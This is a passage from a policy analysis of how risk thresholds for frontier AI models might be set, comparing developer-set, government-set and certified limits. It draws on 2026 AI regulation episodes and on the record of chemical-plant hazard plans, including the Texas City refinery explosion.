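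Each of these numbers combines a judgement about how much harm to accept with an estimate of how equipment fails. A legislature could make that judgement for AI now. The HSE's criterion for 50 deaths includes a probability, but the American state laws' 50-casualty definition of a catastrophe does not. In the earlier invented example, a model added one successful biological attack a decade. If each attack killed 50 people, the added risk would be 500 times the HSE's limit. With 2 attempts a year instead of 20, it would still be 50 times the limit, so even a very uncertain estimate can show whether a model exceeds the limit when the estimate is far from it. But engineers based their estimates on long records of valve and engine failures, and AI has no comparable record of catastrophes.

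### A common method for AI

Anterola and colleagues tried to derive limits for AI anyway. They propose a common minimum with a shared way of measuring it, and would leave any company free to be stricter. For deliberate misuse, they measure expected harm per year. The harm that AI adds through one type of attack is

(*N*₁ × *P*₁ × *h*₁) − (*N*₀ × *P*₀ × *h*₀),

where *N* and *P* are, as before, the yearly number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds, and *h* is the harm from each success. The first bracket describes the world with the model and the second the world without AI.

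One of their cases is ransomware against large companies. They assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, half of them successful, at $4 million each, for a baseline of $100 billion. A model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, then adds 10% more attempts, of which 60% succeed. The added attempts cause

5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion

of harm a year. The total rises to $112 billion, and subtracting the baseline leaves the $12 billion.

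The 60% success rate comes from tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the success rate by multiplying the chances of getting through each phase of an attack, and got 8.4%. At that rate, the added harm would fall to $1.7 billion. If AI raised the success rate to 60% for all attempts, not just the added ones, the added harm would be $32 billion.

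Anterola and colleagues add up the harm from ten types of attack and get $67.9 billion a year for a model that anyone can use online. They then adjust for the form of release. Publishing the model for download doubles the harm, while limiting it to vetted customers cuts it to about $0.3 billion. They compare these totals with $1 billion, a figure taken from the state laws. Across the plausible range for the baseline, $100 billion to $1 trillion, the harm is above that figure with public access and below it with vetted access. The result for public access is more reliable because the researchers assumed the adjustments for release rather than measuring them.

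The comparison with $1 billion is also weaker than it looks. The $1 billion in the state laws refers to damage from a single incident, while most of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, fraud and other common crimes. Under the paper's assumptions, types of attack that typically cost $1 billion or more each time they succeed contribute only about $10 million of the total. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and present the whole calculation as an illustration.

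Their proposed limit for cyber risk would require a developer to add safeguards if its model completed the simulated attack even once, using fixed software and a fixed computing budget. They chose this point because no model before 2026 had managed it. The limit doesn't depend on the dollar estimates of harm, which could not have identified this point. By the same method, a model that failed every attempt would still add an estimated $49.9 billion in harm a year.

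Regulators would need to set the number of attempts carefully. To guard against flukes, Anterola and colleagues would apply the rule to the lower end of a confidence interval, but a single success puts the lower end of their chosen interval above zero. A model that succeeds 2% of the time would therefore cross the threshold in 18% of ten-attempt tests and 87% of hundred-attempt tests.

Even an imperfect common limit would have applied equally to GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the test attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI rated it "High" under its own framework and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on the same test, but Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold. According to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), Anthropic still held the model back from broad release as too dangerous. The public therefore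 depended on the company's judgement rather than on a written commitment.

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence to support a limit. They divide an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage to get the overall chance. AI models already help a great deal with planning, but the hardest stages involve materials and practical skill. If planning already succeeds four times in five, perfect help with it would raise the overall chance by only a quarter, while raising the chance of preparing a usable weapon from 1% to 5% would multiply the overall chance by five. Existing tests mostly measure the planning stages, and too few sophisticated attacks have occurred to check any estimate.

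The most relevant evidence comes from Anthropic's trials of how much its models improve experts' written plans. Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below a warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. The trials were small and Anthropic published no margins of error, so Anterola and colleagues can describe what a biological limit should look like but can't yet supply one that a regulator could apply.

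They treat automated AI research differently because it could worsen many dangers rather than lead to one particular kind of harm. Their limit is progress at five times the normal rate for at least three months. It combines existing thresholds from OpenAI, which refers to a fivefold speed-up lasting several months, and Anthropic, which refers to a doubling over a year. Three months at five times the normal rate produce 15 months of progress, and a year at double the rate produces 24, so both put a developer 12 months ahead of schedule.

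To apply the test, Anterola and colleagues use an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's models rose from 145 to 161 points in the 134 days before Mythos Preview, or about 44 points a year. That is 2.7 times the earlier trend of about 16 points a year, and below the limit. The test detects acceleration only after it has happened and can't show whether AI caused it. It is also hardly an external standard, because Anterola and colleagues deliberately chose a level that all three leading developers had implicitly accepted.

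### ARI's conditions for a federal law

ARI sets six minimum conditions for a federal law:

- Developers alone do not set the safety standards.
- The standards are mandatory, and government has the final authority to set and enforce them.
- Models must pass substantive and transparent evaluation before release, and testing continues afterwards.
- A clear procedure exists for restricting or pausing a model in the most serious cases.
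- Independent examiners verify compliance, starting with government's own.
- Federal law overrides state law only narrowly, and only if it meets the other conditions.

Complying with the federal standards would not protect a developer from lawsuits, so liability would continue alongside them. ARI argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that the leading developers have already retreated from some of their own commitments.

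ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that developers still write frameworks with their own thresholds, but that a regulator set a minimum for each kind of danger. The regulator would review these minimums on a fixed cycle and could never reduce the margin of safety. If one developer showed that a stronger safeguard worked, the regulator could require it of every developer. A cautious developer could therefore raise the standard for its rivals, though developers might avoid demonstrating safeguards they would rather not pay for.

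### Outdated numbers and weak estimates

Critics of fixed limits point to the speed of AI development. As models improve, the tests that stand in for a limit on deaths per year become obsolete, though the limit itself does not. Anterola and colleagues rejected one well-known hacking benchmark because models already scored about 93% on it. Their own cyber limit will be of little use to a regulator once every new model crosses it, so they propose further limits above it. A legislature could reduce the problem by fixing the acceptable level of harm in law and letting a regulator update the tests, provided the regulator had the staff and expertise.

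Weak evidence is a harder problem. The cyber estimate, for example, ignores the help AI gives defenders, and there is no estimate for biology. Supporters of government limits can reply that developers lack the same evidence. A developer that writes "expert-level help" into its framework is also guessing how much harm will follow, and a published government estimate would at least let outsiders dispute the guess. But a government's mistake would affect every developer at once. An overly strict limit would delay useful models across the industry, and an overly loose one might give developers an official excuse to do no more than it requires.

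### The June 2026 restrictions

Officials can also restrict models without publishing any limit, as the US government did in June 2026. At the start of the month, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary review of advanced models for up to 30 days before release (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, Associated Press). On 12 June, before the government had finished developing that process, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's new models Mythos 5, which has strong hacking abilities, and Fable 5, a public version with safeguards to block those abilities.

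The order barred access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees, and Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for everyone. Kahn reported that, according to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Officials told the company they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and could draw similar abilities out of other public models, including GPT-5.5. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, and also found no risk beyond those of other public models.

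On 26 June the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline. That order of release may have been sensible, since a strong model limited to vetted defenders can be less dangerous than a weaker one open to everybody. But the government hadn't published a criterion, so outsiders couldn't check whether officials had reasoned that way.

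The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 government-approved customers at the government's request, although it had concluded that the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold. OpenAI objected to making this kind of process the "long-term default". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that officials were deciding company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

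The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security problems, tell the government about malicious use, and contribute to standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). None of these promises specifies a capability level that would bring the controls back, so other developers could learn little from the episode about what would trigger an order against them.

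Some observers saw the order as punishment, because Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that hostility to Anthropic wasn't the only motive, although the government treated OpenAI more mildly. Either way, the episode is a stronger argument against unwritten criteria than against government limits. Anthropic itself said that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

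Under ARI's plan, an emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The order against Anthropic would have expired on 15 June without such a request. But a new statute would protect developers from a similar order only if it also restricted the use of export controls, since the Commerce Department could otherwise use them to bypass the new procedure.

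## The case for outside approval or certification of developers' thresholds

Judging a threshold takes less knowledge than writing one. An examiner who could not have designed a developer's virology test may still notice that it leaves out laboratory work. Outside approval relies on this difference. It is a middle position between developer-set and government-set thresholds, in which the developer drafts its own threshold and safeguards and an outsider accepts, certifies or audits them. Supporters disagree about who the outsider should be and what should happen after a refusal. By contrast, SB 3444, a 2026 Illinois bill, offered developers legal protection without outside review.

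| Arrangement | Who can say no | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case, as in British offshore oil | A government regulator | The firm may not operate |
| Licensed private certification | A certifier that the developer chooses | The developer may still release models but loses protection from some lawsuits |
| Audit under the White House Accord | An auditor that the developer hires | A committee of the developer's board receives the auditor's report |
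| SB 3444, which never became law | Nobody | The developer earns protection from lawsuits by publishing its own protocol |

### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

A safety case is a firm's written argument, with evidence, that its operation is safe enough. Britain made one a condition of offshore oil production after the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988, workers on this North Sea platform took a safety valve off a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. The night shift didn't know the valve was missing and started the pump when another pump failed. The resulting leak led to an explosion and fires that killed 167 people.

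Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990 that the night shift should have learned of the repair through the platform's permit system, but the system worked badly. Government inspections had been too superficial to reveal this. The rules of the time mostly prescribed equipment, and Cullen wanted each operator to examine the hazards of its own platform instead. The government moved offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the HSE, and 1992 regulations introduced the safety case.

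Under those regulations, an operator had to identify every hazard that could cause a major accident and show that it had reduced the risk as far as was reasonably practicable. The HSE then accepted or rejected this safety case, and operating without an accepted case was a criminal offence. The operator also had to follow its case and get the HSE's acceptance again before making a material change. An American AI developer, by contrast, can loosen its framework without anyone's approval.

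Operators were not completely free to set their own risk criteria. Each platform needed a refuge where the crew could shelter until they escaped, and HSE guidance capped the annual chance of losing that refuge in an accident at 1 in 1,000.

In the simplified AI example, the developer would have to argue that releasing its model would not help anyone make a biological weapon. It might claim that the model can't troubleshoot experiments, that filters would block dangerous questions even if it could, and that thieves couldn't steal an unfiltered copy. A regulator might reject the first claim if the developer had tested it only with written questions, not in a laboratory trial with novices. The developer would still set the limit and choose the test, but it would have to defend both to a regulator who could stop the release.

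Requiring a safety case reverses the burden of proof. A state attorney general has to show that a developer broke the law, while a safety-case regulator can refuse approval because the developer hasn't provided enough evidence of safety. The burden matters most when there is little evidence. Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set a limit for biological weapons, and a developer would have similar trouble proving that its model was safely below one. Depending on how strict it was, a regulator might reject every advanced model or accept them all, so it needs a criterion of its own. If it doesn't publish that criterion, developers face the same uncertainty that Anthropic did in June 2026.

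Outside review can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An independent adviser had reviewed the work without stopping it.

### Ball's licensed certifiers

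A safety-case regulator needs staff who understand frontier models well enough to challenge their developers. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later advised the White House, proposed giving most of that work to private bodies. A legislature would create a commission to license certifiers that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry. Each certifier would publish safety and security standards and audit its clients once a year. Developers could choose whether to take part.

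A certified developer would be immune from tort claims over customers' misuse of its models. This safe harbour would not cover recklessness, deceit or gross negligence. It also would not cover harm from a model that escaped the developer's own systems, or claims under statutes such as consumer protection laws. A developer that failed certification could go on releasing models but would face ordinary liability.

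Under this plan, the certifier would write the standards, so a developer would give up more control over the limit than an offshore operator does. In return, the developer could choose its certifier. The commission would have no broad power to make rules, so no public body would decide how much risk is acceptable.

Ball defends the immunity by comparing AI with other basic technologies. People who lose money to telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and AI will have at least as many uses as the telephone. Without the immunity, juries with no expertise would write the first safety standards, in whatever order cases arrived. Lawyers would also pursue the richest defendant. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built with models from Anthropic and Alibaba. If a business had used Manus in a way that hurt someone, Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue,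 whatever its share of the blame.

The telephone comparison has a weakness. An AI developer can train a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, but a phone company can't easily build a network that blocks fraud. Ball also observes that many of the industries with this kind of protection are among the most heavily regulated in America. For AI developers, certification would have to take the place of that regulation.

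Certification could lead some developers to adopt safeguards that liability alone would not. In the earlier example, a $30 million safeguard halved a 0.2% yearly chance of a $50 billion harm, but a strictly liable developer that could pay only $20 billion declined to buy it. That developer expects to pay $40 million a year in damages. Suppose the harm would come entirely from customers' misuse, and a certifier requires the safeguard in exchange for immunity. The developer would then spend $30 million on the safeguard instead of an expected $40 million on damages, so it gains from certification if the other costs of certification are below $10 million. But immunity is worth less to a developer that expects to escape liability. One that expects to escape it half the time has only $20 million at stake, less than the price of the safeguard, and would stay out.

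Competition between certifiers could also weaken standards. Ball wants several certifiers, so that competition keeps costs down and lets them try new methods, such as monitoring developers with AI agents. But developers can save money by choosing an undemanding certifier, so a strict one may lose clients, and its rivals may relax their standards to attract those clients.

Ball's answer is to let the commission revoke the licence of a certifier that behaves negligently, for example by ignoring its clients' violations. Every developer it had certified would then lose its immunity. If Companies A and B both use a lenient certifier and B's model causes a major disaster, A can lose its immunity too, which gives A a reason to avoid that certifier.

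The strength of that reason depends on how likely revocation is. Suppose a lax certifier lets Company A, the developer with $20 billion, skip the $30 million safeguard, and revocation would leave A without immunity for a year, at a cost of $40 million. If the commission acts only after a disaster, and B has a 0.2% yearly chance of causing one, A's expected loss from revocation is $80,000 a year. Revocation would have to be at least 75% likely each year to outweigh the saving. A longer loss of immunity would lower that figure, as would exposing A to claims for harm already done. Even so, the commission would have to catch lax certifiers through its regular audits rather than wait for disasters to reveal them.

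Revocation also harms developers that have done nothing wrong. There are so few frontier developers that one certifier might cover most of them, and the commission might hesitate to expose them all to lawsuits at once. Ball accepts that the power is blunt and intends it for serious misconduct.

Certifiers would probably have to recruit from AI companies, and some recruits would have a financial interest in their former employers. Ball suggests requiring these recruits to sell their holdings or limiting how many people from the industry a certifier may employ. Legislators could also limit the immunity to harms below a set size, such as $500 million of property damage. For larger harms, courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care but let victims prove otherwise.

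### Audits under the White House Accord

American developers have meanwhile promised audits that carry no legal reward or penalty. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company sets up internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team checks that the controls work. An external auditor separately assesses the controls, and an independent board committee receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

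*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes the signatories' declaration that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The auditor's task of assessing whether the company's controls work fits that principle. A developer with effective controls and a very permissive threshold could pass the audit.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the administration and the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on some. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and the companies will "aim to" have a board committee review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force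 sets deadline for external auditor*.

The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they also have no deadline for finishing. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

An audit could still affect a developer's liability. If an auditor warned the board that a control had failed and the company did nothing, the warning would help a victim prove negligence. That gives directors a reason to act on bad reports, but also gives the company a reason to hire an auditor who puts little in writing.

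Illinois's audit requirement has legal force, but it too mainly concerns whether developers keep their own commitments. A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would go further by requiring big developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess their models' catastrophic risks. These evaluators could directly contradict a developer's determination. The proposal has divided the industry, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

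### SB 3444 and protection for publishing

Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator in Illinois, introduced SB 3444 in February 2026. Under the bill, according to the official synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a developer that published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. The trade news site PPC Land (2026) reports that the bill defines these harms as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm would have to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

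The protocol had to describe the developer's risk thresholds and what the developer would do on reaching them, but the bill set no minimum for either. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. None of these routes required anyone to approve the thresholds.

Ball's immunity is narrower than SB 3444's in several ways. A developer would have to pass yearly audits to keep it, and it would cover only misuse by customers, while SB 3444 also covered harm by models acting on their own. Ball's optional size limit would remove full immunity for the largest harms. SB 3444 protected developers from liability only for the largest harms, so a careless developer could owe damages for destroying $900 million of property but nothing for destroying $1.1 billion.

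The case for developer-set thresholds depends on developers expecting to pay if their thresholds prove too lax. SB 3444 would have removed most of that expectation. Take the same $30 million safeguard and a developer rich enough to pay the full $50 billion, which would buy the safeguard under strict liability. Suppose that SB 3444 applies, and that after a catastrophe a jury would find recklessness one time in ten if the safeguard was missing and never if it was in place. Going without the safeguard then costs the developer

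0.2% × 10% × $50 billion = $10 million

a year in expected damages, so it saves $20 million by declining. Juries would have to find recklessness at least 30% of the time to change its decision.

Publishing thresholds doesn't restore developers' incentive to set strict ones, because a developer gets the same protection from a lax threshold, and a strict one costs more to meet. A strict threshold might even increase the developer's legal risk, because victims could use a breach of it as evidence of recklessness. Competitors' stricter practices would also matter less in court, since victims would have to prove more than a lack of reasonable care.

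OpenAI nevertheless supported the bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its Global Affairs team testified that inconsistent state laws could create friction without making anyone much safer. A company spokesperson said the approach would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, told Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, that the bill was a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic backed a rival bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026), which would have made developers comply with their published plans.

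Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind usually does not matter legally when its activities are highly dangerous, and that intent would be very hard to prove in an AI case. Governments can pair special liability rules with other protections, as the United States has done for nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act, which governs compensation for US nuclear accidents, led to industry-funded insurance pools, which paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Weil told Politico that nuclear regulators also know fairly well which rules prevent disasters. Weil thinks that if the government covered AI's worst risks without comparable regulation, it would be giving up on reducing them.

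The liability shield lost support quickly. By mid-April, according to PPC Land, Cunningham had written that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief from liability. OpenAI also moved away from the shield, telling Politico that it would work with states towards a consistent framework with penalties like those in California and New York. On 22 May the Illinois Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee, and the bill has not advanced since.

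OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, which has no such shield, before the legislature passed it that month (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*).

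## Do firm-written hazard plans prevent accidents? The record of chemical plants

American chemical plants have operated under firm-written hazard plans since the 1990s, so they have a much longer record than AI developers. Congress ordered the system in 1990, largely in response to the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands, and a 1989 explosion at a Phillips plant near Houston. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued its Process Safety Management standard in 1992. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) followed in 1996 with its Risk Management Program, which also covers risks to people living near the plants.

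A plant that holds more than a set quantity of a listed chemical must work out what could go wrong in each process and write down how it will run, maintain and change the equipment. EPA also requires it to model a worst-case release, plan for emergencies and send the agency a summary. EPA sets stricter duties for more dangerous processes. A process needs only a minimal programme if its worst-case release would not reach the public and it has had no accident with off-site effects in five years. EPA's strictest tier is almost identical to OSHA's standard.

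Neither agency sets a tolerable level of risk. A plant's staff may find that an overfilled tank could explode, but the company decides whether that is unlikely enough to accept. Unlike a British offshore platform, the plant doesn't need a regulator's approval before operating. Its equipment must follow recognised engineering practice, which engineering societies and industry bodies mostly define, but two plants with equally sound equipment can accept very different risks. The industry's voluntary programme, Responsible Care, also requires managers to assess accident risks and write plans without specifying a level of performance, as Coglianese and Nash (2006) point out in *Management-Based Strategies*.

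### Two plants with the same hazard

Many chemical companies use layer-of-protection analysis to decide how many safeguards to install. They estimate how often a triggering failure will occur, then multiply by the chance that each safeguard fails to stop it. The federal rules allow this calculation but don't require it.

Suppose a valve sticks open and starts to overfill a tank 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. An alarm tells the operators to shut off the flow, but they fail to do so one time in 10. A relief valve then releases the pressure safely, except for one time in 100 when it fails. The expected frequency of accidents is

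0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year,

or one in 10,000 years. A firm whose criterion is 0.0001 can stop there. A firm whose criterion is 0.00001 must add another layer, such as an automatic shutdown that fails no more than one time in 10. Both firms have analysed the hazard and followed their plans, so both can comply with the law. If 10,000 plants ran this process, the looser criterion would allow about one accident a year nationally and the stricter one about one a decade.

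The firm also chooses the numbers that go into the calculation. If the operators actually miss half the alarms, the accident frequency is 0.0005, five times the looser criterion. Multiplying the failure rates also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Suppose the plant skimps on maintenance, so that for 1% of the time neither the alarm nor the relief valve works. The frequency becomes

0.1 × (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0011,

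eleven times the calculated figure. An inspector who read only the calculation would see no difference between this plant and a well-maintained one. An AI developer that multiplies the failure rates of a model's trained refusals and a separate output filter makes the same assumption, which fails if one style of prompt gets past both.

### Toxic releases under state planning laws

The best-designed study of firm-written plans in manufacturing concerns routine pollution. During the 1990s, 14 states passed laws requiring plants to review their use of toxic chemicals and write plans for reducing it. One was the Massachusetts law, which does not require firms to carry out their plans. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared changes at plants covered by such laws with changes at other plants, using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the country.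 This comparison matters because toxic releases were falling nationally anyway.

Plants under the planning laws cut their total releases by roughly 30% more than other plants. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by changing a process so that it created less waste. The additional reduction lasted about six years after a state adopted its law and then faded. Plants may have found the cheap improvements in the first round of planning, with few left for later rounds.

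Bennear measured pounds of toxic chemicals released, not rare disasters. A plant can cut its solvent emissions by a third and remain just as likely to explode. The incentives also differ, because a plan that finds wasted chemicals can pay for itself, while a safeguard against an explosion that would probably never have happened looks like pure expense. The study is therefore good evidence that compulsory planning can lead managers to act on savings they had overlooked, but much weaker evidence that it makes them spend money on other people's safety.

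The plants also reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a working paper on the same kind of state programme, found that when a programme made regulators better able to monitor plants, reported releases could rise or fall, depending on whether regulators could verify the reports. Some of the measured improvement might therefore be a change in reporting.

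### What the accident histories show

EPA's programme required each facility to file a five-year history of its serious accidental releases. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School analysed the first set of histories, which covered the five years to June 1999. *Predicting and Confirming the Effectiveness of Systems for Managing Low-Probability Chemical Process Risks* (Rosenthal, Kleindorfer and Elliott, 2006) reports that 15,430 facilities had 1,970 accidents in that period, about one per facility every 40 years.

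Regulators had expected a large improvement. A European review had found that management failures contributed to more than 85% of reported major accidents, which suggested that better management systems could prevent most of them. OSHA predicted that its standard would cut the risk by 80% in years six to ten and prevent 264 deaths a year. But an earlier Wharton analysis found no statistically significant trend in accidents or injuries between 1995 and 1999. European data were similarly flat, although Europe had adopted comparable rules.

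The American result is weaker evidence against the plans than it first appears. OSHA issued its standard in 1992, so the data cover only the beginning of the period for which it had predicted the 80% reduction. They also provide almost no evidence about EPA's own programme, because plants did not have to comply with it until June 1999. If companies kept poorer records of older accidents, the early years would look safer than they were, which could hide a real decline in accidents.

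Rosenthal and colleagues suspected that good management does prevent accidents but that many firms, perhaps most, had not adopted it. They pointed out that neither EPA's nor the European Union's requirements distinguished an effective management system from an ineffective one before an accident. A firm could therefore satisfy the rule with a plan that did little. Coglianese and Thomas Menzies add, in The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, that such rules depend on firms being able to assess their own hazards.

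Telling good plans from bad ones is much easier for everyday injuries than for major accidents. At one company, a staff safety survey predicted injury rates across 12 facilities with a correlation of −0.87, and employees' answers predicted them better than managers' did. A similar study of major process accidents at six European chemical plants had too few incidents for a robust result and had to rely partly on softer measures.

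Over a longer period, reported accidents have fallen substantially. The later figures below come from EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to loosen the programme.

| Period | Facilities | Accidents per year | Average years between accidents at one facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years to June 1999 | 15,430 | 394 | 39 |
| 2014 | 12,396 | 147 | 84 |
| 2023 | 11,510 | 81 | 142 |

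The accident rate per facility was about 72% lower in 2023 than in the late 1990s. That is close to the improvement OSHA had predicted, but it came decades later. The drop is probably too large to be chance, although some of it may reflect changes in which facilities the programme covers.

The cause is harder to establish. Bennear could compare states with and without planning laws, but the federal rules apply everywhere, so there is no similar group of plants without them. Better equipment, pressure from insurers, lawsuits and the closure of old plants could all have contributed. The record is consistent with firm-written plans preventing many accidents, but it doesn't show how many they prevented, or whether a regulator's limit would have prevented more.

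Another count moved in the opposite direction, rising from 83 in 2021 to 131 in 2025. The campaign group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility based it on incident reports to the US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, and Inside Climate News covered the analysis in *Chemical Accidents Rise, Analysis Shows, as Trump Administration Proposes Weakening Safety Rules*. These reports follow different criteria from EPA's, and the Board began requiring them only in 2020, so the rise may reflect better reporting by companies. But EPA's figures stop at 2023 and wouldn't show a more recent increase in accidents.

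Neither count is good evidence about the worst accidents. The Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) warns that catastrophes are so rare that trends in incident reports may not show whether a rule prevents them. According to *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, by the environmental law group Earthjustice, industry has reported more than 2,800 incidents and 113 deaths at facilities in EPA's programme since 2004. A single explosion, at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, killed 15 people, equal to 13% of those deaths.

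### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at the Texas City refinery were restarting a unit after maintenance. They pumped liquid into a 170-foot distillation tower for hours without letting enough out. The written procedure called for a level of about 6.5 feet, but the liquid reached 158 feet and overflowed into the pipes at the top. Relief valves opened as designed and sent it to an old drum with a stack open to the air. Flammable liquid shot out of the stack and the vapour ignited, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

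The Chemical Safety Board reported in 2007 that operators had broken the refinery's own rules by overfilling the tower in almost all start-ups since 2000. They worried that too little liquid would damage the furnace. Nothing had exploded, so the unsafe level had come to seem normal. This is an example of threshold drift, a change over time in how a limit is worded, measured or applied. The written limit stayed the same, but the operators applied a looser one.

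The safeguards had deteriorated in similar ways. One high-level alarm sounded early in the start-up, but operators were used to running the tower with that alarm on. A second alarm failed. Workers had reported faults in the level instruments before the start-up, and managers went ahead without repairing them. If operators routinely ignore the alarm in the layer-of-protection example, it prevents nothing, and the accident frequency is 0.001 a year instead of 0.0001. The written calculation would stay at 0.0001 unless somebody compared it with what operators did.

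Amoco, which owned the refinery before its merger with BP, had a safety standard that called for phasing out drums like this one in favour of flares, which burn the vapour safely. But in 1997 the refinery replaced the drum with a similar one. Flammable vapour had escaped from the drum's stack in eight earlier incidents. The refinery also required a hazard review before anyone put trailers near a process unit, but contractors' trailers were placed close to the drum without a completed review. All 15 people who died were in or around those trailers.

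BP managers were reassured by the refinery's injury rate, which in 2004 was the lowest in its history and about a third of the industry average, even though three workers died there in accidents that year. An independent panel that BP set up under former Secretary of State James Baker concluded that the company had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of explosions.

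Rosenthal and colleagues' figures show why a plant's injury rate has so little to do with its risk of a serious chemical release. The average facility in EPA's programme had about three recordable injuries a year, mostly from ordinary workplace accidents. It had a serious release once in 40 years, and each release caused about one injury on average, so releases accounted for about 0.025 injuries a year. If a plant halved its ordinary injuries while its risk of a release rose tenfold, its total would fall from about 3 injuries a year to about 1.7, and it would look much safer. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it judged its biological safeguards by the number of everyday complaints about its chatbot.

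### The cost to BP

BP faced several kinds of external liability, and they took years to resolve:

- In 2005 it agreed to pay OSHA about $21 million, then a record.
- In 2007 it agreed to plead guilty to a felony under the part of the Clean Air Act that created EPA's programme, and to pay a $50 million criminal fine. It admitted that required procedures for maintaining equipment and starting the unit safely either did not exist or had been ignored.
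- In 2009 OSHA found that BP had not fixed many of the hazards it had promised to fix and proposed a further $87 million. BP contested this, then agreed in 2010 to pay $50.6 million and spend at least $500 million on safety at the refinery.
- In 2012 it agreed to pay another $13 million to settle most of the remaining violations.

These penalties for breaking safety rules total about $135 million. BP set aside about $2.1 billion, roughly 15 times as much, for claims by injured people, bereaved families and others. That was still only about a tenth of its $22 billion profit for 2005. Liability should work best in a case like this, where the company is solvent, the victims are identifiable and the cause is obvious. Yet the prospect of such claims had not led managers to replace the drum. OSHA's 2009 findings suggest that even after the explosion, paying for the harm did not make BP correct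 every hazard promptly.

### EPA's rule since 2017

EPA has reversed the direction of its programme with each change of party in the White House. It added requirements in January 2017, removed most of the new accident-prevention measures in 2019 and restored many of them in 2024. EPA called the existing programme effective in the 2024 rule's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* but said that major accidents kept happening. The American Chemistry Council argued in *ACC Calls on EPA to Change Course on Problematic Changes to RMP* (2024) that the agency was discarding a successful approach.

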